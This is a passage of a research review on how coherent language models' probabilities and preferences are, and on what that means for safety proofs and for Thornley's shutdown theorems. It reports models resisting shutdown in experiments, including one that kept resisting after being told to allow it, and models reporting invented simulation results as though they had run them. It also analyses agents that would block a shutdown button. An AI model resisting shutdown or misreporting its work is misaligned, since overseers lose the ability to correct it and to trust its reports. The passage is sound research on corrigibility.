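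Cho and Koshiyama's scores are better evidence of incoherence than of optimism. They interpret a sum above 100% as optimism, but their score can't show that because it equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives success 65% and failure 50% gets +15, and so does one that gives success 50% and failure 65%.

The drift towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths describe can't explain these sums. With two options, it raises the probability of the less likely answer by as much as it lowers that of the more likely one, so the total stays at 100%. It does predict a total above 100% with three options, as in Jev's case, because the neutral prior pulls each of the three probabilities towards 50%.

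Training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant can change the sums substantially. It lowered them in all five Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared and raised them in all four Llama models. The average went from 116% to almost exactly 100% for Qwen3-14B, and from 94% to 119% for Llama-3.2-3B. Coherence can therefore improve or worsen as a side effect of training for something else. Models can also follow one rule of probability better than another. Five of the models seldom rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, but in 27% to 47% of tests their probabilities moved the wrong way as the evidence in the question grew stronger.

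### Why good calibration doesn't imply coherence

In its documentation, TypeSafe describes Jev as calibrated but warns users not to expect its answers to separate questions to add up. These statements can both be true. The forecaster with the barometer, for example, was calibrated on both questions, even though her answers summed to 1.3 on some days and 0.7 on others.

Over all her days, though, the average sum was exactly 1. Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that whenever the answers to each question are calibrated, their averages must be coherent. This is because a calibrated forecaster's average answer equals how often the event happens, and frequencies obey the probability axioms. The answers on any one occasion can still be incoherent.

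A system whose answers are incoherent even on average can't be calibrated. Exactly one of the three labels applied to each of Li and colleagues' items, so calibrated answers would have summed to 1 on average. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average, so its answers to those yes/no questions were poorly calibrated. Showing this doesn't require knowing which labels were correct.

Kato develops this into a method for calculating a minimum calibration error from the answers alone, and applies it to four predictors, including Jev, on two datasets. The minimum was above zero in all seven main tests, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. A minimum of zero would not have shown that a predictor was calibrated. A system that answered one third to every label and two thirds to every negation would pass all of Li and colleagues' coherence checks while providing no information about any item.

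Calibration can be equally uninformative, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run rate is calibrated, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They also found that calibration can improve while coherence gets worse. As they used more samples to estimate a model's confidence in each answer, calibration error fell, but questions with the same meaning increasingly received different confidence. With an estimate that used a wide range of values, the model's confidence broke the rule that a statement can't be more probable than one it implies in 31% of checks. Better calibration is therefore not evidence that a model satisfies the assumptions of a safety proof.

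Calibration also varies between models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each and asked how confident they were in their answers. It scored them by average squared error, so guessing with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score at 0.103, while five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

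This score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A human volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%, but the volunteer's score of 0.105 was almost as good. The volunteer must have been better at recognizing which answers were doubtful. The benchmark can't detect incoherence, because it doesn't compare answers to related questions.

### Rare events, long tasks and real beliefs

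Potash kept only items with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and Cho and Koshiyama wrote theirs to fall between 20% and 80%. If the persistent gaps that Potash found also appeared at small probabilities, they would raise or lower a risk by a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4. A similar gap reversed the guardrail's decision in the hospital patch example. Nobody has shown whether gaps near a 1% limit are larger or smaller than this. Jev couldn't enforce a limit much stricter than 1% because it rounds to two decimal places. None of its yes/no answers in Li and colleagues' study was below 1%.

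A poor choice of measure could also hide serious errors. Suppose a model's stated probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, but its stated probability of avoiding it is 99.99%, which implies a risk of one in ten thousand. The two risks differ by a factor of a hundred, or 4.6 in log-odds, but by Andrews and Sarkar's measure the stated probabilities are only 0.00005 away from coherence, which is as small as the rounding errors in the stock experiment. For catastrophic risks, researchers would have to measure gaps in log-odds or something similar.

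The tests also omit long tasks. They ask models short, separate questions, but an AI agent makes many judgements in sequence. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration matters especially for agents because one bad decision can affect everything that follows. Small inconsistencies could also add up. If an agent gives each of ten steps a 92% chance of success when its other answers imply 90%, it will put the whole plan's chance of success at 43% instead of 35%.

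A stated probability may also not be a belief at all. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not match what it believes, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that a stated confidence may partly reflect how the model follows instructions. The problem is serious for Qwen3.8-27B, because its two sets of probabilities disagree and neither is obviously what it believes.

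Ku and colleagues recommend distinguishing a model's underlying ability from its performance on a particular test. An incoherent answer may result from awkward wording, and GPT-OSS-120B's nearly coherent answers to fourteen questions at once are consistent with this explanation. But a guardrail that queries the model one question at a time has to use the answers it gets, whatever the model's underlying ability. Even perfectly coherent answers would not be enough to apply a safety proof, since a model could state them while acting on something else.

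## Do language models update and act on their beliefs coherently?

Language models often break Bayes' rule when they update, and their actions only partly follow the probabilities they state. Letting a model reason before it answers greatly reduces both failures, at least on small problems where the prompt supplies the numbers. The argument for deference assumes that neither failure occurs, and tests that compare answers to related questions at one moment can't detect either.

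### How far do models move on new evidence?

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift an agent between two hypotheses. The change in the log-odds should equal

log [P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis)].

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the two quantities in models from five families. In one item, the model completes "My favourite author is", the hypotheses are William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark about preferring social observers. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce each name with and without the remark, and how likely it was to produce the remark after each name. They made 6,460 such comparisons, using a separate instance of the model for each measurement.

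The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. A GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion scored 0.74. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91).

A correlation can't show whether the updates are the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed on expected changes, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model, and 0.48 for the Qwen model. Noise in the expected changes flattens a fitted slope and could explain some of the shortfall, but updates this small would matter. Suppose the file assistant starts 70% sure that the user wants a folder deleted, and a "no" is 3.5 times as likely if she wants it kept as if she wants it deleted. After a "no",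 its credence should fall to 40%. With a slope of 0.48 it falls only to 56%, and the program deletes the folder.

These models were all small by current standards and had not been trained to be assistants. It is also debatable whether the method measures beliefs. The probability that a text continues with "Jane Austen" is a forecast of what some writer will say, and Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such probabilities match the beliefs a model would act on.

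### Predictable changes of mind

If a model satisfies the martingale property, its current credence shouldn't predict which way it will move next. He and colleagues test this by fitting a straight line:

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant.

They call the slope M the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern they call belief entrenchment. If a credence of 0.5 doesn't change on average and M is 0.1, then a credence of 0.8 will rise by an average of 0.03 at the next step of reasoning, and a credence of 0.2 will fall by the same amount. These changes can add up over many steps.

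The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read each step of reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructing the models to think critically made almost no difference. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. But the debate estimates were noisy, so this is weak evidence that debate fixes the problem.

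A positive score doesn't prove incoherence, because He and colleagues average over what actually happened rather than over the model's own probabilities. A coherent forecaster who started out too cautious, giving a probability of 0.6 to claims that were nearly always true, would also drift upwards as she learned more. That drift should improve her forecasts, but He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate where the score was further from zero.

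*From Drift to Coherence* avoids this ambiguity by using the model's own probabilities to do the averaging. A model answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, drawing each answer from its current probabilities while its earlier answers remain in view. If it starts at 60% for option B, then its probability for B at the tenth answer, averaged over many such runs, should still be 60%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. (A level average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it, because drifts in different runs could cancel out.)

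On a set of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time going by the probabilities it settled on. Starting the prompt with five answers sampled in the ordinary way reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. It isn't obvious which of these sets of probabilities to call the model's credences.

### Updating with room to calculate

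*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the most encouraging results on updating. It compares models with an exact Bayesian reasoner in two games. In ProteinWorld, the model runs experiments to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt states the prior and every probability distribution the model needs, so the game tests whether the model can carry out a Bayesian calculation. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. Here the Bayesian reasoner uses the model's own judgements of how likely each answer would be for each animal, so the game tests whether the model's updates fit its other judgements.

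Without reasoning, all five models tested made large errors after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian player that chose its own experiments did. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In 20 Questions, the best of the three, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

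The models couldn't solve a harder version of ProteinWorld by reasoning alone, because its likelihoods have no exact formula and have to be estimated by simulation. They recognized that they needed a simulation, but some reported invented results as though they had run one. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

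Current models can follow Bayes' rule when given a prior and a set of likelihoods, and a guardrail could use that ability. This is weaker evidence about how well they update when they have to supply those numbers themselves, as a robot would when guessing what a person wants. The results for 20 Questions, which come closer to that situation, were good but less exact.

### Do actions follow stated beliefs?

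Suppose a model states a 30% risk of disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, and 18 of those 40 have it. Of the 60 it doesn't diagnose, 12 have it. The stated risk is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients have the disease. But 45% of the patients it diagnosed have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, so the model must have used information that its stated 30% leaves out.

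*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for this pattern. The test doesn't depend on how the model weighs different mistakes, because if an agent acted on a belief of exactly 30% in every case, its decisions about the patients could differ only at random.

The experiment covered four diagnostic tasks and four systems: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each system stated the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in another, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of system and task failed the first test, because adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease. The reduction averaged 15% for Llama and was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek. Only one combination clearly failed a second test, which checked whether choices shifted consistently towards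 diagnosis as the stated risk rose.

Failing the first test doesn't show that a model is dishonest. If it believes the probability is 45% for some patients and 20% for others but reports those beliefs imprecisely, its actions will contain information that its reports don't. Passing doesn't show that a model is honest either, because a model that always stated one tenth of the credence it acted on would pass both tests. The credence it acted on could still be calculated from the stated one, but a guardrail that relied on its statements would underestimate every risk tenfold.

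*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers beliefs from behaviour. Its authors gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, three asking for a probability in some form and 13 asking for a decision. They fitted a single number to each case and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

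Some of the prompts worded the same decision differently. The model might be told to act if the risk exceeds one third, or that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that maximizes expected value should act at the same credence each time. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to act when the decision was framed as a bet. These framing effects largely vanished in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold.

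This is good evidence that a strong model's answers to one question share a common cause, but it doesn't show that answers to different questions are consistent with each other, because the method assigns each case its own number and never compares related events. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* did check the law of total probability, and found that models whose actions matched their stated beliefs weren't necessarily the ones that obeyed it.

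### Bad beliefs or bad choices?

When a model makes a poor decision, it may have believed the wrong thing or chosen badly given its belief. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these errors by splitting the total loss into two parts. The belief loss is the loss from following the stated belief instead of the true probability, and the optimization residual is the loss from not taking the best action given the stated belief.

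For example, suppose a false hail warning carries a penalty of 3, a missed storm carries a penalty of 7, and the true probability of hail is 40%. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for issuing a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for staying silent. A model that states 20% should stay silent, because at that probability the expected penalty is 2.4 for a warning and 1.4 for silence. Its belief loss is therefore 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it issues the warning anyway, the residual is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1 and the total loss is zero. A negative residual may mean that the model acted on a better belief than the one it stated, though it could also be luck.

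Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases and asked for their beliefs and decisions about a new case in separate conversations. When the cases had at most one yes-or-no feature, several frontier models with reasoning, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors in beliefs or decisions. With five features, errors appeared, and for the models that had made none on the simple problems, they came mainly from beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made large errors even on the simplest problems.

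To find out why a model's action sometimes doesn't match its stated belief, the researchers told GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without it. They suggest that when a reasoning model's action and stated belief don't match, it is probably mainly because the model acted on a different belief, rather than because it calculated badly.

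Training results also suggest that a model's actions can fail to match its stated beliefs. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state more accurate probabilities, its separately elicited decisions improved much less than its probabilities did. Its stated probabilities barely changed when they trained it to make better decisions. Accurate stated probabilities are therefore not enough to show that a model will make good decisions.

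Models' actions match their beliefs less closely in games with hidden information. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared models' moves with the best replies to their stated beliefs. Agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.17 for a Mistral model, and was slightly below chance for OLMo. But the belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent and the action prompt didn't, so part of the mismatch may come from asking about two different situations. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also found that stated beliefs and moves can disagree in a chess variant. It cites similar findings from betting, tool use and conversations in which users challenge the model.

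Decoding a belief from a model's activations doesn't establish which belief the model used. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers inferred how much it valued each position from its past moves. They then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the belief decoded from its activations. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, although the decoded belief became less precise. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

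The researchers also tried to change the model's moves. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that endorsed its second choice usually made it switch, even when its first choice had a probability of at least 95%. Pushing its activations towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push of the same size. So a probability that researchers can read from a model's activations may not guide its behaviour.

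### Which credences is a theorem about?

A theorem about an agent's choices applies to the credences that drive those choices, even if the agent reports different ones. In the hotel example, if 5% of Alice's answers are wrong, Rob asks her before booking when it is 60% sure that she wants the hotel, but books without asking when it is 90% sure. Suppose Rob says it is 60% sure but acts as if it were 90% sure. An engineer who applies the theorem to the stated figure will expect Rob to ask first, but Rob will book the hotel without asking.

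A guardrail uses outside software to compare the model's stated probability with a limit, so measurements of stated probabilities apply directly. A better-informed belief elsewhere in the model doesn't help if it never reaches the software. For a system that learns its values, the relevant credences are the ones it uses to score its plans.

One of two plausible readings of the evidence is that models have something like beliefs and report them imperfectly. This fits the finding that a single inferred number can predict 16 kinds of answer, and it explains why actions reveal slightly more than reports do. There is also causal evidence for it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions with an option to abstain. They added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the activations of Gemma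 3 27B. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it.

This experiment shows that a pattern inside the model controls whether it answers, but doesn't show that the pattern is a credence. The researchers built the pattern by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where it didn't, so the pattern may partly represent willingness to answer. They also found that a model's stated confidence and its output probabilities each helped predict when it would abstain, but that both captured only part of a richer internal state. A proof that uses P(X) requires a single number, which a richer state might not provide.

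On the second reading, a model has no single set of credences, and each prompt produces its own set. Filbry and colleagues found that when questions came in separate conversations, a bettor could exploit the answers in more than half of cases for nearly every model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, Gemma-4-31B was exploitable in only one of 30 cases. They suggest that nothing persists between conversations to keep the answers consistent. Beliefs may also shift within a conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model picks a secret object and answers questions about it. The answers can stay consistent with each other while the object changes.

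In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models reasoned about the same case several times and were asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. Two copies of one model, given the same facts, can therefore hold noticeably different beliefs by the time they act.

Each reading seems right over a different range. Within one conversation and about one question, the strongest models behave much as if they had a credence and reported it with some error. Across conversations or separate lines of reasoning, it makes less and less sense to speak of "the model's credences". This makes the proofs harder to apply, because deference theorems assume an agent that carries one probability distribution from one decision to the next. A long task may involve many instances of a model,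 each with its own context. If a person tells one instance that it has misjudged her wishes, a theorem about conditionalization applies to the others only if the correction reaches them and they give it the same weight.

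## What happens when preferences are incoherent too?

If an AI system's preferences are incoherent, there may be no single set of credences that explains its choices, in which case a theorem about P(X) doesn't apply to it. Some kinds of incoherence also let other people exploit the system and drain its resources. Incomplete preferences also depart from the textbook ideal, but they need not make a system exploitable. One proposal would give AI agents incomplete preferences so that the agents don't resist shutdown.

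### How choices reveal credences

Suppose the file assistant can choose between $10 if the user wants the folder deleted and $10 if a random number generator produces an event with a 60% chance. If it values the two options equally, its credence that she wants the folder deleted is 0.6. Leonard Savage built on this idea in 1954 to prove that an agent whose preferences among uncertain options obey his axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility with one probability distribution and one utility function. Economists call results of this kind representation theorems.

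An agent with cyclic preferences may have no probability distribution that fits them. Suppose the user will open exactly one of three files today, and the agent would rather bet $10 on the first than on the second, on the second than on the third, and on the third than on the first. No distribution fits these preferences, because the first file would have to be both more and less probable than the third.

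When preferences are incomplete, more than one probability distribution may fit them. If the program has no preference between the bet on deletion and the random number generator for any chance from 40% to 70%, every credence in that range fits its choices equally well.

Even orderly choices determine an agent's credences only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on which possibility is true. With a credence of 0.6 and stakes of +10 and −10, deleting the folder was worth 6 − 4 = 2. It is worth the same to a program with a credence of 0.75 and stakes of +8 and −16. If all the second program's values are rescaled in this way, it will make the same choices as the first in every case. The difference in credences therefore doesn't affect a theorem about behaviour, but it does matter for a guardrail that uses the credence itself.

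### A money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose a shopping agent has these preferences, starts with a mushroom pizza, and will pay 10 cents to swap a pizza for one it prefers. It swaps mushrooms for pineapple, pineapple for onions, and onions for mushrooms. It now has the pizza it started with and 30 cents less, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost $30.

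An agent that foresees these trades could refuse the first one, but more elaborate money pumps work on agents with foresight. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can be used to defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

Language models' preferences can be incoherent too. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its opening example, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first lead, but in a separate session it prices the second higher.

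Either answer alone is defensible, since the second lead is worth more on average ($280 against $240) and the first is safer. Together, they expose the model to a money pump. Suppose the model holds the second lead and will buy or sell the first for $230 and the second for $270. A trader offers it the first lead in exchange for the second, and it accepts because it prefers the first. The trader then buys the first lead from the model for $230 and sells it the second for $270. The model has its original lead back but has lost $40.

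### Incomplete preferences

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Improving one option slightly distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two $10 prizes will take either one if it rises to $11. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This example is from Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems*. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

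There is an apparent money pump here too. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps both for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. Then it swaps the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and ends up with what it started with minus the dollar.

But its preferences don't require it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. The agent turned down the egg with a dollar, so it keeps the album. He shows that this policy protects the agent from every pump of this kind, without ever requiring it to choose something it likes less, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead.

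The policy also requires the AI to remember what it turned down. A language model may not be able to do this if it makes the first swap in one conversation and considers the second in another.

### Will capable agents become expected utility maximizers?

Yudkowsky and others have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none. They expect that highly capable agents won't do this, and so will behave like expected utility maximizers. If this is right, proofs that assume expected utility maximization may become more applicable as AI improves. The usual worries about such agents, including that they will seek power and resist shutdown, would also become more pressing.

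Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the first step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent
- transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z
- independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same
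- continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gambles between X and Z are better than Y and some are worse

Neither this theorem nor Savage's mentions exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

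Thornley seems right about the theorems, but training may still push agents towards coherence. Developers train agents to do well at tasks, and an agent that wastes money by trading in circles will do worse. Training should therefore remove preference cycles that lower the agent's performance during training. It should be less likely to remove cycles that nobody exploits, or gaps in preferences that the agent handles with a sensible policy. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the simple argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites as a challenge to treating AI agents as goal maximizers.

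### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The dispute matters for shutdown because two of the three theorems about agents with a shutdown button in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) assume completeness. The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent might believe, for example, that a press is 30% likely if it leaves the button alone, 10% likely if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% likely if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

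The main premise is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. The other premises are that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, and that it thinks at least one step ahead. It must also not care how probability is divided between options it is indifferent between, and not mind tampering with the button as such.

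An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem. Thornley's second theorem shows why that is hard to arrange if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent can shut down early or late, and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case. There are then 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Now suppose it has no preference between 3 facts with early shutdown and 3 with late shutdown. Because its preferences are complete, it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer 4 facts with late shutdown to 3 with early shutdown. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome. The agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each of these preferences gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

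The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere. If the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to interfere.

Thornley assumes that the agent's beliefs about each action form a probability distribution over everything that might follow. If its credences in "pressed" and "unpressed" summed to 1.1, the proof of the first theorem wouldn't apply. But as with Nayebi's negative result, an incoherent agent may well behave just as badly as a coherent one.

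### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley proposes avoiding this problem by giving up completeness and training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if it shut down at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because adding a fact to one side doesn't make the agent prefer that side.

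Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that under further conditions such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the length of the trajectory. Suppose the fact-finder can get straight to work or spend some time blocking the button first:

| | Facts if shut down early | Facts if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
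| Get to work | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the button first | 3 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 facts from getting to work and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 from blocking the button, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent uses equal weights for both actions. Blocking is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6, which is less than 7, so the agent gets to work. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes the aim as an agent that never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

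Like causal indifference, this design keeps the agent's credence in shutdown from affecting its decision, but errors in its other credences can still do so. If incoherent credences led the agent to expect 12 facts instead of 9 from blocking the button and shutting down late, blocking would be worth 7.5 and it would block. In this example, the overestimate must exceed 2 facts to cause the failure. So the proposal doesn't rely on complete preferences, but it still depends on fairly coherent beliefs.

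*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent learns to vary the length at random and to do as well as it can at each length. In later experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), agents in small gridworlds came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Random choice alone doesn't prove that an agent has a preferential gap, though, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. Researchers would have to check that the agent still chooses at random when one of the lengths is made slightly better.

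### Missing premises and lost performance

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem doesn't show that it is hard to build agents that would shut down before causing a catastrophe, because the agent in the theorem hasn't been asked to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but prefers to drop them when told to.

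A shutdown request also gives the agent evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the agent values shutting down at 0, carrying on without a catastrophe at 10, and carrying on with one at −1,000. If it thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that probability to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent will want to shut down.

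This reply depends on how the agent updates. If its log-odds move only half as far as they should, its credence rises to about 0.7%, carrying on is still worth nearly 3, and it ignores the request. A Qwen model in the study by Imran and colleagues underreacted by about this much. The reply also assumes that the agent cares whether it causes a catastrophe. Thorstad accepts this, and argues that anyone who uses the theorem to predict disaster must show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

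He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when it would interrupt a list of maths problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

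These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They matter less to an engineer who wants a guarantee, because she can't assume that the agent will care about people and interpret their requests correctly.

Thorstad also objects that agents trained by Thornley's method perform worse. In one of Thorstad's gridworlds, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 100, the trained agent would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. Thorstad compares the trained agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of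 usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

The loss comes from the same feature that makes the agent safe. An agent that extends its own running time whenever this is productive also has a reason to prevent shutdown. Designers would need some way to tell the agent which extensions people want.

### How coherent are language models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes. In answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility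 more than 60% of the time.

Earlier tests of spending decisions, which Andrews reviews, also found that GPT-3.5 was highly consistent. Its average score was above 0.997, so treating its budgets as about 0.3% smaller would typically remove the contradictions. But these tests involved only two goods at a time.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the results of Mazeika and colleagues with a more demanding test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B and prefers an improved A to A, it should also prefer the improved A to B. Otherwise it has a cycle that a trader could exploit. A model passes on an outcome and a statement if it chooses each better version over the statement at least as often as any worse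 version. The table shows the percentage of passes for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini, so coherence didn't simply increase with scale. Reasoning helped five of the six models. When models compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which versions were better.

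The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A model fails if it reverses even once in six steps, so if reversals were independent, a reversal rate of about 8% per step would produce the 59.5% average. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chooses B over A passes however good A becomes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but its choices changed little across the seven versions, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity.

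*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of rankings explains the remaining inconsistency better than a single ranking with random noise. If a model had a single ranking plus independent noise, and chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The paper reports significant violations of this rule for every model and dataset tested. A mixture of rankings can produce cycles even if each ranking is coherent. For example, a model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

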